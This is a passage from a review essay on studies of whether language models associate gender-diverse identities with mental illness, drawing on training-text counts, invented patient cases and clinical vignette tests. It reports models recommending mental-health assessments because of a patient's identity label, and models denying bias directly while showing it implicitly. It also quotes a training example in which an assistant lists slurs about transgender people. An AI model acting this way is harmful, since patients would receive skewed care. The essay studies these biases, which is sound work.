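Known illness rates don't obviously explain some of the shifts in Hafner and colleagues' audit, such as the rise of "measles" after "genderfluid" in the largest Llama model or "intermittent explosive disorder" after "transgender" in RoBERTa-large. In T5 3B, "self-harm" is among the three terms that rise least after "nonbinary", the opposite of what one would expect for a group with high rates of distress.

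A few oddities like these could be noise, and the association with depression could still partly reflect real rates. But anyone who defends the models on those grounds has to explain why they would have learned the real rates for depression but not for measles.

### Counting words in the training text

If the associations come from text, they should match what the text contains. Two studies from 2024 tested this by counting. *Seeds of Stereotypes* searched for the names of 18 diseases in a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the first Llama model's training data. About 43% of the disease mentions had a gender term within 50 words, but only 8% had a racial one.

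Of the racial terms near mentions of diseases, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% referred to white people, who make up about 58%. Some of the excess is probably noise, since "black" is also a colour, and some may arise because writers tend to leave race unstated when a person is white. Of the gender terms, 56% referred to men.

GPT-4's output matched these counts only loosely. In its patient descriptions, it overrepresented Black people even more than the text did, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs). It overrepresented Hispanic people with tuberculosis, although the text underrepresented them. *Seeds of Stereotypes* suggests that models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or reach them through a third concept, such as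 poverty. GPT-4's training data is secret, so the mismatch could also mean that it learned from different text.

Chen and colleagues avoided this last problem by testing the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public text collection. They counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned in it near terms for six racial groups and three genders. Then they measured the probability the models assigned to sentences stating, for example, that patients with a disease are usually women in America, using ten wordings of each statement. For 15 of the diseases, they could also compare the resulting rankings with official US rates.

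The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the models' rankings and the real rates was close to zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the text, particularly for gender, but agreement on race was generally poor there too. Other models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, scored no higher than 0.35.

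One of the 15 conditions was "mental illness". The table compares the counts, the real rates and the ranking by Llama 3 70B, with 1 for the group that the model found most probable:

| Group | Mentions near mental illness in the Pile | US rate per 10,000 people | Llama 3's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 514,463 | 1,810 | 2 of 2 |
| Women | 452,074 | 2,720 | 1 of 2 |
| White | 80,879 | 2,390 | 2 of 5 |
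| Black | 64,684 | 2,140 | 3 of 5 |
| Hispanic | 16,558 | 2,070 | 5 of 5 |
| Asian | 11,649 | 1,640 | 1 of 5 |
| Indigenous | 12,516 | 2,660 | 4 of 5 |

Llama 3 correctly ranks women above men for mental illness, although the Pile mentions men more often. But it ranks women above men for all 15 conditions, including heart attacks, and the real rate is higher among women for only six. It also ranks Asian people first for all 15, although they have the lowest rate of mental illness of the five groups. The correct ranking for women is therefore not evidence that the model's associations reflect real rates of mental illness.

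The same blanket preferences explain some of the correlations. A model that always ranked women first would be right six times and wrong nine times, which gives a tau of −0.20, and one that always ranked men first would score +0.20. Mistral 7B has exactly these two scores. It ranked women first for all 89 diseases when the sentences were in Chinese and men first for all 89 when they were in French, although the American illness rates were the same in both cases.

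The racial comparison in *Cross-Care* is less fair. Chen and colleagues compare raw counts of mentions with rates per 10,000 people, but a raw count also depends on how large a group is and how often people write about it. White people would come first in most counts even if every text matched the real rates.

This matters even more for nonbinary people, who never ranked first in the Pile counts or in the Pythia and Mamba models. Suppose a collection of text mentions men a million times, 1,000 of them near "depression", and nonbinary people 10,000 times, 100 of them near "depression". The raw count is ten times higher for men, but the share of mentions near "depression" is 0.1% for men and 1% for nonbinary people. A model that had learned these shares would give a log probability ratio of +2.30. So *Cross-Care* doesn't conflict with Hafner and colleagues' results. Counts could explain those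 results only if they were divided by each group's total mentions, separately for mental and physical illnesses.

Soetan made a similar comparison for ClinicalBERT in 2026, using words about behaviour instead of diseases. "Refused" occurs 15.4 times per 10,000 words in the hospital notes of Black patients and 7.8 times in those of white patients, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. In 21 of 32 significant results, the model's shift in probability was in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias arises mostly inside the model and isn't inherited from the data.

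That conclusion goes too far. If the model and the notes were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 results would disagree by chance, and the observed 21 isn't reliably more than that. Soetan also sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record. The model wasn't trained on that record, so it could learn a link with race only from notes that mention it. ClinicalBERT was also trained on general text before the notes, so some of its associations may come from that text. The study does suggest that one can't infer a model's associations from the frequencies in its most recent training data.

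Text for general readers also differs from text by clinicians. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that the frequency of a medical abbreviation in web-based training data can differ from its frequency in hospital notes. It also found that models were better at explaining abbreviations that were common in the training data.

### Generated patients and real ones

Researchers can also have a model invent patients and compare them with real ones. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 1,000 short cases for each of 18 conditions. It made 97% of sarcoidosis patients Black, 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients women, and 96% of multiple sclerosis patients women. The real shares of women are about 66% for rheumatoid arthritis and 76% for multiple sclerosis, according to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic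 Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which found the same exaggeration for multiple sclerosis in a small open model. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. When told to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two models produced 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. For each condition, the researchers subtracted a group's real share of US patients from its share of the generated ones, so a group that makes up 40% of real patients and 60% of generated ones scores +20 points.

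| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median difference for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions more than 20 points out for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions more than 20 points out for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The figures for GPT-4 come from the earlier study, which used slightly different prompts. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but never included a number. Docking and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by making them explicit.

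A model can exaggerate a group's share of patients without having the wrong rate. If two-thirds of patients with rheumatoid arthritis are women, the most typical patient is a woman, and a model that describes a typical patient 1,000 times will describe 1,000 women. Docking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. This explanation works less well for race. The rates in *Cross-Care* and the population shares in *Seeds of Stereotypes* imply that hypertension is about a third more common among Black adults than among white adults, but that white people with hypertension outnumber Black people with it by roughly three and a half to one, so the typical American with hypertension is white. A model that overrepresents Black patients may be treating a higher rate within a group as if it were a larger share of all patients.

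None of Zack and colleagues' 18 conditions is psychiatric. Docking and colleagues used the same method and the same US estimates, and the conditions they discuss are all physical. Neither study covers transgender or nonbinary people. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, ran a similar test on three Chinese models, but only for hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B. Ethnic minorities make up 10.3% of people with hypertension in China, but they made up 20.2% of the hypertension cases that Qwen wrote and none of Baichuan's, so these two models erred in opposite directions.

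The closest evidence for mental illness comes from Keough, who had four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, fill in a standard depression questionnaire for imaginary patients. The patients differed in race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and Keough instructed the models to use the real likelihood of symptoms in each group. Across 28,800 responses, the models scored every group too high. Among the patients who weren't transgender, 18.2% reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

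The simulated difference between women and men was nevertheless close to the real one, at 0.84 points compared with 0.94. Real Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults, but simulated Black patients scored 0.13 points lower than simulated white patients, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. So on the same questionnaire, models can reproduce one real difference between groups, miss another and get the overall level badly wrong.

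Keough's results also imply that the models scored transgender patients about 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than others. Only 16 simulated patients in the study had severe depression, and all 16 were transgender. The national survey has no matching figure, so nobody can say whether a difference of about three points is too large, too small or correct. The claim that models merely reflect real rates therefore cannot currently be checked against a representative sample for transgender people, the group at the centre of the pathologisation debate.

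General evidence counts against the idea that the associations reflect real illness rates. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of questions about real populations, found models' knowledge of such distributions "quite poor". *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* reports that models assigned the female sex to nearly all psychiatric patients. If women outnumbered men 2 to 1 among those patients, only two-thirds would be women.

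### When may a group rate inform a judgement about one person?

A model that had learned the true rates could still misuse them. *Seeds of Stereotypes* warns that an accurate association does harm when a model takes it to the extreme, as when "women are more likely to have lupus" turns into "only women have lupus". But it also argues against removing all references to demographic groups, because knowing which groups a disease affects can improve care. Doctors routinely use group rates, and a rule against them would make medicine worse, but it is hard to say which uses are sound.

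An illness rate should inform a decision only if it is relevant to that decision. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 nonbinary people see a doctor about the same kind of chest pain. In each group, 50 have heart disease. Anxiety causes the pain in 100 of the men and 300 of the nonbinary patients. Anxiety is twice as likely as heart disease for the men and six times as likely for the nonbinary patients. But the chance of heart disease is 5% in both groups, so the case for a heart test is equally strong. A doctor or a model that investigates only the most likely explanation will make a dangerous mistake, even if the rates it uses are accurate.

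Evidence about the individual usually matters more than the group's rate. If depression affects 8% of one group and 24% of another, about three-quarters of the second group still don't have it, and a few questions about sleep and mood will reveal more than the patient's identity does. If minority stress explains the higher rate, the patient's experience of rejection or violence is also more informative than the word "transgender". How the doctor uses the rate matters too. Using it to offer a short questionnaire, if such extra screening is justified at all, is less risky than using it to withhold a test.

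Recorded rates may also include earlier clinicians' errors. If doctors diagnosed transgender patients with psychotic disorders too readily, as the American Psychiatric Association acknowledges, their records will show a raised rate. A model that learned from those records would suggest the diagnosis more often, and any doctor who agreed would add another case to the records.

It is also hard to tell whether a model uses illness rates sensibly. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that language models predicted illness better when given patients' demographic details. But one model's explanations stated both that diabetes is more common among white Americans and that it is more common among Black and Hispanic Americans. The paper warns that the improvement may come from unstable shortcuts about groups rather than evidence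 about the patient.

Zack and colleagues conclude that real prevalence doesn't account for the differences in GPT-4's diagnoses across race and gender. They gave it 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or gender, and it did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for the groups in which that disease is more common. In a case of breathlessness caused by a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic and anxiety disorder higher for women than for men (an average position of 7.5 against 8.6 on a list of ten). Taken alone, this difference could look like a reasonable adjustment, because panic disorder is more common in women.

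## Do larger models and chat training remove the associations?

The probing studies mostly used base models, many of them small or old. Most people use larger models that developers have trained to be polite. If size or chat training stopped models from associating gender-diverse identities with mental illness, the probe results would mainly be of historical interest. Much of the evidence on size and chat training concerns other stereotypes, so it is weaker evidence about illness words.

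### Size

Hafner and colleagues found that one association does grow with model size. In sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is ...", they measured how strongly each model linked male sex characteristics with "a man" and female ones with "a woman". Across the sixteen models, the rank correlation between parameter count and link strength was 0.89. The average log ratio rose from 0.42 in T5 Small to 3.22 in Mixtral. Some of this increase may just reflect better knowledge of English, since most people with a prostate are men. The worry is about people who don't fit the pattern, such as a transgender woman whose anatomy a medical system could get wrong.

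This result isn't about illness, and Hafner and colleagues report no size trend for illness words. The number of significant gaps per model has a rank correlation with size of about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with sixteen models. The largest model has more significant gaps than the smallest in four of the five families, but in Llama the number falls from four to two.

*WinoQueer* (2023), a benchmark of stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey, also found no significant correlation between a model's size and its bias score. The Dutch version, *WinoQueer-NL*, includes three pairs of smaller and larger models of the same type. The larger model's average score was higher in two pairs and lower in one, and the difference was at most about five percentage points.

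### What chat training changes

Chat training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. A penalty discourages large changes from the model as it was at the start of this second stage.

If a user asks whether nonbinary people are mentally ill, annotators will prefer an answer that rejects the idea, so training makes the offensive answer improbable. But if a nonbinary patient has chest pain and the model suggests anxiety, an annotator may find the answer sensible, because seeing the bias requires comparing it with the answer for an otherwise identical male patient. Training on the first kind of question may also reduce bias in the second, but this isn't guaranteed.

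Developers may not notice if chat training fails to remove the associations. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading families of chat models. All the bias benchmarks that developers used covered women and men, but only two included any gender-diverse identity. One included "non-binary" and the other included transgender men and women.

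The best-known example of a bias that survives chat training is dialect prejudice, reported in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024). Training that targets the word "Black" may not change how a model responds to a cue like dialect. The parallel with illness is imperfect because the probe sentences name the identity openly and only the stereotype is indirect.

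### A word association test for chat models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, studied chat models that appear fair on the usual direct tests. In 98% of cases where a question gave too little information to single anyone out, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell. In 70 yes-or-no decisions, it said yes about 90% of the time, whether the person was a woman, a man or nonbinary.

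Psychologists face a similar problem with people who deny being prejudiced, and many of them use the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words and faces with two keys, and they typically respond faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. A chat model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues measured its choices instead. They gave it a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding", "office", "children" and "salary", and asked it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is:

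score = (share of Julia's words that concern family) + (share of Ben's words that concern work) − 1

Suppose the model gives Julia six family words and two work words, and Ben one family word and five work words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or 0.58. It would be 1 if the words split completely along stereotyped lines, and 0 if they were evenly mixed.

Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones. The table gives some average scores from the main run, with refusals counted as zero.

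| Groups compared | Words assigned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| black, white | negative, positive | 0.71 |
| disabled, abled | negative, positive | 0.63 |
| old, young | negative, positive | 0.42 |
| women, men | family, career | 0.36 |
| mental illnesses, physical illnesses | negative, positive | 0.18 |
| gay, straight | negative, positive | −0.12 |

The mental illness test compares "schizophrenia" and "depression" with "diabetes" and "appendicitis", much like the comparisons in the probing studies. But it measures whether models attach negative words to mental illness, not which people they link with it. The word lists contain no terms for transgender or nonbinary people. The models also attached negative words to "straight" slightly more often than to words for gay people, which shows how hard it is to generalise from one group to another.

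A high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a strong association, because a slight preference can determine nearly every choice, as it did in Havinga's tests. The test also included no base models, so it shows that associations exist after chat training but not whether the training weakened them.

Larger models tended to score higher. Bai and colleagues report averages of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.25 for the three Llama 2 chat models, in order of size. They suggest that training may have erased some associations from small models while larger ones kept them. Another possibility is that small models follow the instructions less well and assign the names haphazardly, which would give a score near zero. The newer GPT-4o showed very little improvement over GPT-4.

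### Do the associations predict choices?

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the associations carried over to choices between two people. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommended which one should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. In two sets of these tasks, the models made the stereotyped choice 62% and 64% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Larger models were no more biased than smaller ones on these tasks. The models refused about a fifth of the decision tasks.

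To see whether associations predicted choices, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. In their regression, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by 2.68. The predicted chance of a stereotyped choice was 61% at a score of 0, which means no measured association, and 81% at a score of 1. That difference is sizeable, but the association score explains only a small part of the variation in choices (the pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is 0.10).

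The design probably strengthens the link. GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it chose between Julia and Ben, so the list may have influenced its choice. The two tasks also used the same stereotypes. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic, but they also see it as the reason the test predicts well.

Their comparison of relative and absolute decisions may matter more for medicine. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered yes or no about one person than when it had to assign two roles to two people. A medical query usually concerns one patient, so the results for pairs may overstate the bias in such queries. Triage, in which a system ranks several patients for the same appointment, is closer to the paired test.

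### Chat training and gender-diverse people

Unlike Bai and colleagues, Ovalle and colleagues compared models before and after further training. They tested two sizes of Pythia and two of the original Llama, each in four versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with preference training, and one with both. The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on a fixed set of comparisons between answers.

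The models continued 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, continuations were judged negative for transgender and gender-diverse people than for women and men.

| Model | Base | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
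| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The full procedure, which most resembles how developers make chat models, widened the gap in three of the four models and more than tripled it in Llama 13B. DPO alone clearly narrowed it in both Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues also count a reduction in Llama 7B, but the change is tiny and the margins of error almost completely overlap.

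Ovalle and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the training data is part of the reason. Some of the preference data contains insults and other hostile material about transgender people, included to teach the model to refuse. Preference training uses both the better and the worse answer, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data uses only the better one, which may still be bad. In one example from the data, a user asks for insults about transgender people and the assistant eventually lists slurs.

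A text can also portray someone negatively without mentioning illness. For example, the base version of Llama 13B continued a sentence about a proud bigender person with a remark about transitioning slowly. After DPO, it wrote that the person was "living a lie" and feared being fired. A story about losing a job because of prejudice may be bleak without being hostile. Among texts that turned from neutral to negative, the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. A separate category, identity denial, included texts that linked the identity with poor mental health.

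The second experiment comes closer to pathologisation. It used 15,600 pairs of sentences from *WinoQueer* that apply the same stereotype to a gender-diverse or a cisgender group. For each sentence y after a prompt x, Ovalle and colleagues calculated how much preference training had changed its probability:

r(x, y) = log [P(y | x) after training / P(y | x) before training]

This log probability ratio compares two versions of a model instead of two descriptors. If training had affected both groups equally, the sentence about the gender-diverse group would have the higher value about half the time. It did in 51% to 92% of pairs, and significantly more than half the time in seven of the eight trained models. Llama 13B with fine-tuning and DPO had the highest rate.

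These figures don't mean that training made the slurs more common. If it halved the probability of "Transgender people are mentally sick" and cut that of "Cisgender people are mentally sick" to a tenth, the log ratios would be −0.69 and −2.30. The method would then select the first sentence, although both had become less likely. The prompt also asked which group was "more likely", so a model could favour the familiar stereotype because it is the one people repeat.

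WinoQueer includes illness stereotypes such as "mentally sick" and "associated with mental illness". Ovalle and colleagues group these with "confused" and "overly sensitive" under the theme of mental instability. In models trained with DPO, mental instability and the denial of people's identities consistently accounted for 15% to 30% of the stigmatising sentences selected. That share depends on how many sentences on these themes the benchmark contains, so it doesn't show that training favoured illness stereotypes over others. The benchmark also has no matched set of physical illnesses, so the result can't show a specific link with mental illness.

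The trained models showed little sign of simply keeping the base models' preferences. The correlation between a model's preference before DPO and its selections afterwards ranged from −0.37 to +0.21, so in this experiment, probing a model before DPO would have been a poor way to predict its later selections. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers trained them on three public datasets, so current commercial models may behave differently.

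### Attempts to remove the associations

One remedy is to train a model further on text by the people concerned. In the original WinoQueer study, English models preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66.5% of pairs on average, where 50% means no overall preference. *WinoQueer* reports that further training on news about queer issues lowered the scores, and that training on tweets by queer people generally lowered them more. This is promising, but the scores cover stereotypes as a whole. Extra training on Reddit posts weakened one link between women and mental illness in MentalRoBERTa but brought more hostile associations, so a single score isn't enough to judge the effect of further training.

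Another approach is to rebalance the training data, for example by swapping "he" and "she" so that both appear equally often with each occupation. Hafner and colleagues warn that methods built around "man" and "woman" may distort or suppress how a model represents other identities. Swapping identity terms in sentences about illness would also create false statements, for example if "cisgender" replaced "transgender" in a sentence about the diagnostic criteria for gender dysphoria.

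Instructions can also reduce the associations. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people of different races, gender identities, religions and other groups equally, its average association score fell from 0.40 to 0.24, removing about two-fifths of the measured bias. Treating people equally doesn't require ignoring their identity, which in medicine could mean ignoring hormone treatment or anatomy. Bai and colleagues don't think a model should have no associations at all, since it might then be unable to recognise a stereotype. Instructions can also overcorrect. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it included too many women and Black people among the patients it invented.

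A follow-up question may help a user notice the bias. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed Bai and colleagues' word task, then pointed out the bias in its own answers when asked whether it could be wrong. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate its own responses, it flagged very little, but that check looked for harassment, hate and violence, not for stereotypes such as assigning "wedding" to Julia. A follow-up question helps only if someone asks it, and a doctor may not ask if the diagnosis looks plausible.

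Models that reason before they answer could in principle correct the error. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduces some implicit biases but not all. Reasoning models exaggerated the racial make-up of invented patients even more than GPT-4 did, so the improvement may not extend to medicine.

A near-neutral average score is weak evidence that a remedy worked, because it can hide large differences between groups. The thirteen models in *WinoQueer-NL* preferred the stereotyped sentence in 50.5% of pairs overall, where 50% would be neutral, but the average was 79% for non-binary people, 74% for transgender people and 37% for gay people. Phi-4-mini, a chat model, preferred it in 42% of pairs overall, with 81% for non-binary people and 24% for transgender people.

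WinoQueer-NL warns that low scores can reflect a bias against the majority group or the rarity of a word like "cis" instead of fairness, and this may be true of the figure for transgender people. The Dutch benchmark includes some stereotypes about physical illness, such as being contagious or usually having a sexually transmitted disease, but it gives no separate score for illness. A model could therefore improve on the benchmark while still associating non-binary people with mental illness just as strongly.

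## Do models recommend mental-health care because of a patient's stated identity?

Several chat models recommend a mental health assessment more often when a case describes the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender. Describing the patient as homeless or poor often has a similar effect, but in a 2026 study of dizziness the effect was reversed for some groups. Researchers measure these effects with vignettes, which are short written patient cases, by changing only the patient's identity between versions.

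### The emergency department study

The largest test is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system behind the study. They gave each case 32 different patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

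The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black or unhoused. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

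*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, reported an earlier version of the experiment with 500 cases, 23 labels and 432,000 answers. Each case gave the patient's age, complaint, relevant history, examination findings and vital signs, and a control version left out the identity label. The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was "indicated" or "not indicated". Answers to the mental health question varied most with the label.

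The preprint lists five cases in which at least five of the nine models switched to recommending a mental health assessment once the patient had a label. One patient was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. Another was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain radiating to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. In all five cases, the models switched for gay or lesbian patients, transgender men and transgender women. Two physicians reviewed the cases in which most models had switched and saw no clinical reason for the assessment. The researchers chose these cases because so many models switched, so they don't show how common the error is.

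### What "six to seven times" compares

Accounts of the published study differ on the baseline for this ratio. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* uses "than clinically indicated", while the 2026 review uses "than other groups". *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) says the comparison is with physicians' judgement or with the case without identifiers.

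"Clinically indicated" implies the physicians' judgement. The ratio then divides the number of patients the models would send for an assessment by the number who need one according to physicians. This doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because a model might recommend too many assessments for everybody. An example with invented numbers shows the difference:

| | Assessments per 100 patients |
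|---|---|
| Physicians consider necessary | 6 |
| Models recommend, no identity stated | 30 |
| Models recommend, patient labelled transgender | 39 |

For every six assessments physicians would recommend for transgender patients, the models recommend 39, or 6.5 times as many. That is only 1.3 times the 30 they recommend for unlabelled patients, so the models would recommend 24 of the 33 extra assessments without the label too.

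The real label effect was probably larger than in this example, at least for some groups. In the preprint, five labels (bisexual, gay or lesbian, transgender man, transgender woman and unhoused) significantly increased the share of cases in which models recommended an assessment. Across all models, the increases over the control version ranged from 2.5 to 32 percentage points.

The models also differed so much from each other that a single ratio for all nine is a poor guide to any one of them. On the mental health question, the average difference between labelled and control cases was 25% for Qwen-2-72B, 22% for GPT-4o and only 2% for the smaller of two Gemma models. The difference was bigger for the larger model in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but for the smaller model in the Llama pair.

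### A smaller effect in gastroenterology

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to stomach and bowel complaints. A model wrote 100 clinic cases, and two senior gastroenterologists checked them. Ten models then answered four questions about 34 versions of each case, including a control with no identity label, for a total of 136,000 responses. The questions were whether the disease was functional (without visible damage, like irritable bowel syndrome), whether the patient needed further tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether to refer them for mental health care.

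The researchers report substantial and frequent differences only for the mental health question. They give odds ratios, which are the odds of a referral for one group divided by the odds for the control. The odds are the chance of a referral divided by the chance of no referral.

| Label | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black, unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
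| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 | 1.18–1.77 |

Much of the gap between an odds ratio of 1.50 and "six to seven times" could come from the choice of baseline. In the invented example, the odds of an assessment are 30/70, or 0.43, without the label and 39/61, or 0.64, with it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.49. The same answers can therefore produce a ratio of 6.5 against the physicians' judgement and an odds ratio of about 1.5 against the control.

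The baseline doesn't fully explain the difference. The largest rise in the emergency preprint, 32 percentage points, implies an odds ratio of at least 3.8 whatever the starting rate. So at least one label had a bigger effect in the emergency cases than any in the table, even when both are measured as odds ratios.

The two studies' results may differ partly because of the type of complaint. Doctors often consider stress and anxiety when a patient has unexplained bowel symptoms, so models might recommend mental health care for many of the unlabelled patients too, which leaves less room for a label to raise the rate. A mental health assessment is harder to justify after a lifting injury, whether or not the patient has a label. The studies also used different models and labels, and Levartovsky and colleagues did not compare their ten models with each other.

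### Is the identity the cause?

Only the label changed within each case, so the label caused the change in recommendations. But the odds ratios for Black transgender women and low-income patients are nearly the same, so the models may not specifically link being transgender with mental illness. They may recommend assessments for all these groups because they have learned that disadvantaged people are often under stress.

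Homelessness, unlike gender identity, is a circumstance that a doctor might reasonably want to help with, so a higher rate of assessment for unhoused patients isn't necessarily the same kind of error.

The label "Black transgender woman" combines race, gender and transgender status, so researchers would have to compare it with "Black woman" in the same cases to isolate the effect of the word "transgender". Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a full factorial design, which tests every combination of characteristics, might reveal patterns that theirs missed.

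Stating any sexual orientation was sometimes enough to change the recommendation. In four of the five example cases in the emergency preprint, most models also switched to recommending an assessment when the patient was described as heterosexual. Markedness could explain this, since writers seldom mention that a patient is heterosexual. On average, though, LGBTQIA+ patients received about 32% more recommendations than heterosexual patients. One small model recommended fewer assessments for Arab and Asian patients than for the control, so not every label had this effect.

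Chang and colleagues object that researchers usually put the patient's identity at the very start of these vignettes, as in "a 45-year-old lesbian patient", whereas a real medical note would mention it only if the writer thought it relevant. A model may therefore treat the identity as a clue to the diagnosis. Irrelevant details unrelated to identity can also mislead models. In their tests, GPT-4o recommended a heart tracing for a healthy student athlete, partly because the notes mentioned his interest in cardiology.

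*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a fixed link between these labels and mental health referral. The study tested twelve models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each in 34 versions, and repeated every question ten times, for 2.04 million responses. The models recommended mental health referral less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points) and for patients experiencing homelessness (by 7.7 points) than for the unlabelled control.

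Omar and the physician Eyal Klang worked on all three studies, and the designs are very similar, so the reversal probably comes from differences in the complaint or the models. Anxiety is a common explanation for dizziness, and models may suggest it more often for a patient whose identity isn't stated than for one from a group they have learned not to stereotype. Tessler and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the differences were largest in ambiguous cases and that clearer diagnostic information reduced them.

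### Does physical care suffer?

The models in the emergency preprint recommended the extra mental health assessments in addition to physical care, so they did not show diagnostic overshadowing, which would require neglecting the physical complaint. They rated cases as slightly more urgent when the patient was a transgender man or woman, and were more likely to recommend admitting these patients to hospital.

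However, the format makes overshadowing hard to detect. The models answered separate questions about tests and mental health, so they could recommend both a scan and a mental-health assessment. A doctor with twenty minutes, or a model asked for the single most useful next step, would have to choose between them.

### Choosing between two patients

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch and colleagues, February 2026) forces such a choice, but between patients instead of treatments. The researchers tested seven models in English and Spanish, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and Llama 3 70B. They began with Bai and colleagues' word association task, in which the model assigned positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender".

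The models mostly assigned the negative words to "transgender" in both languages, and did so consistently in the appearance, risk and veracity categories. When the researchers asked directly whether it was appropriate to attribute good traits to one group and bad traits to the other, every model's answer was no. The risk category combines "suicide" and "self-harm" with words such as "danger" and "assault" in a single score, so the score doesn't show whether the models linked transgender people with mental illness.

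In the second experiment, each model managed the queue for a medical service. It received the names, ages, birth sexes and gender identities of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender, and had to choose who went first. The researchers used 100 pairs and showed each in both orders, so a model that always chose the patient listed first would choose each group exactly 50% of the time.

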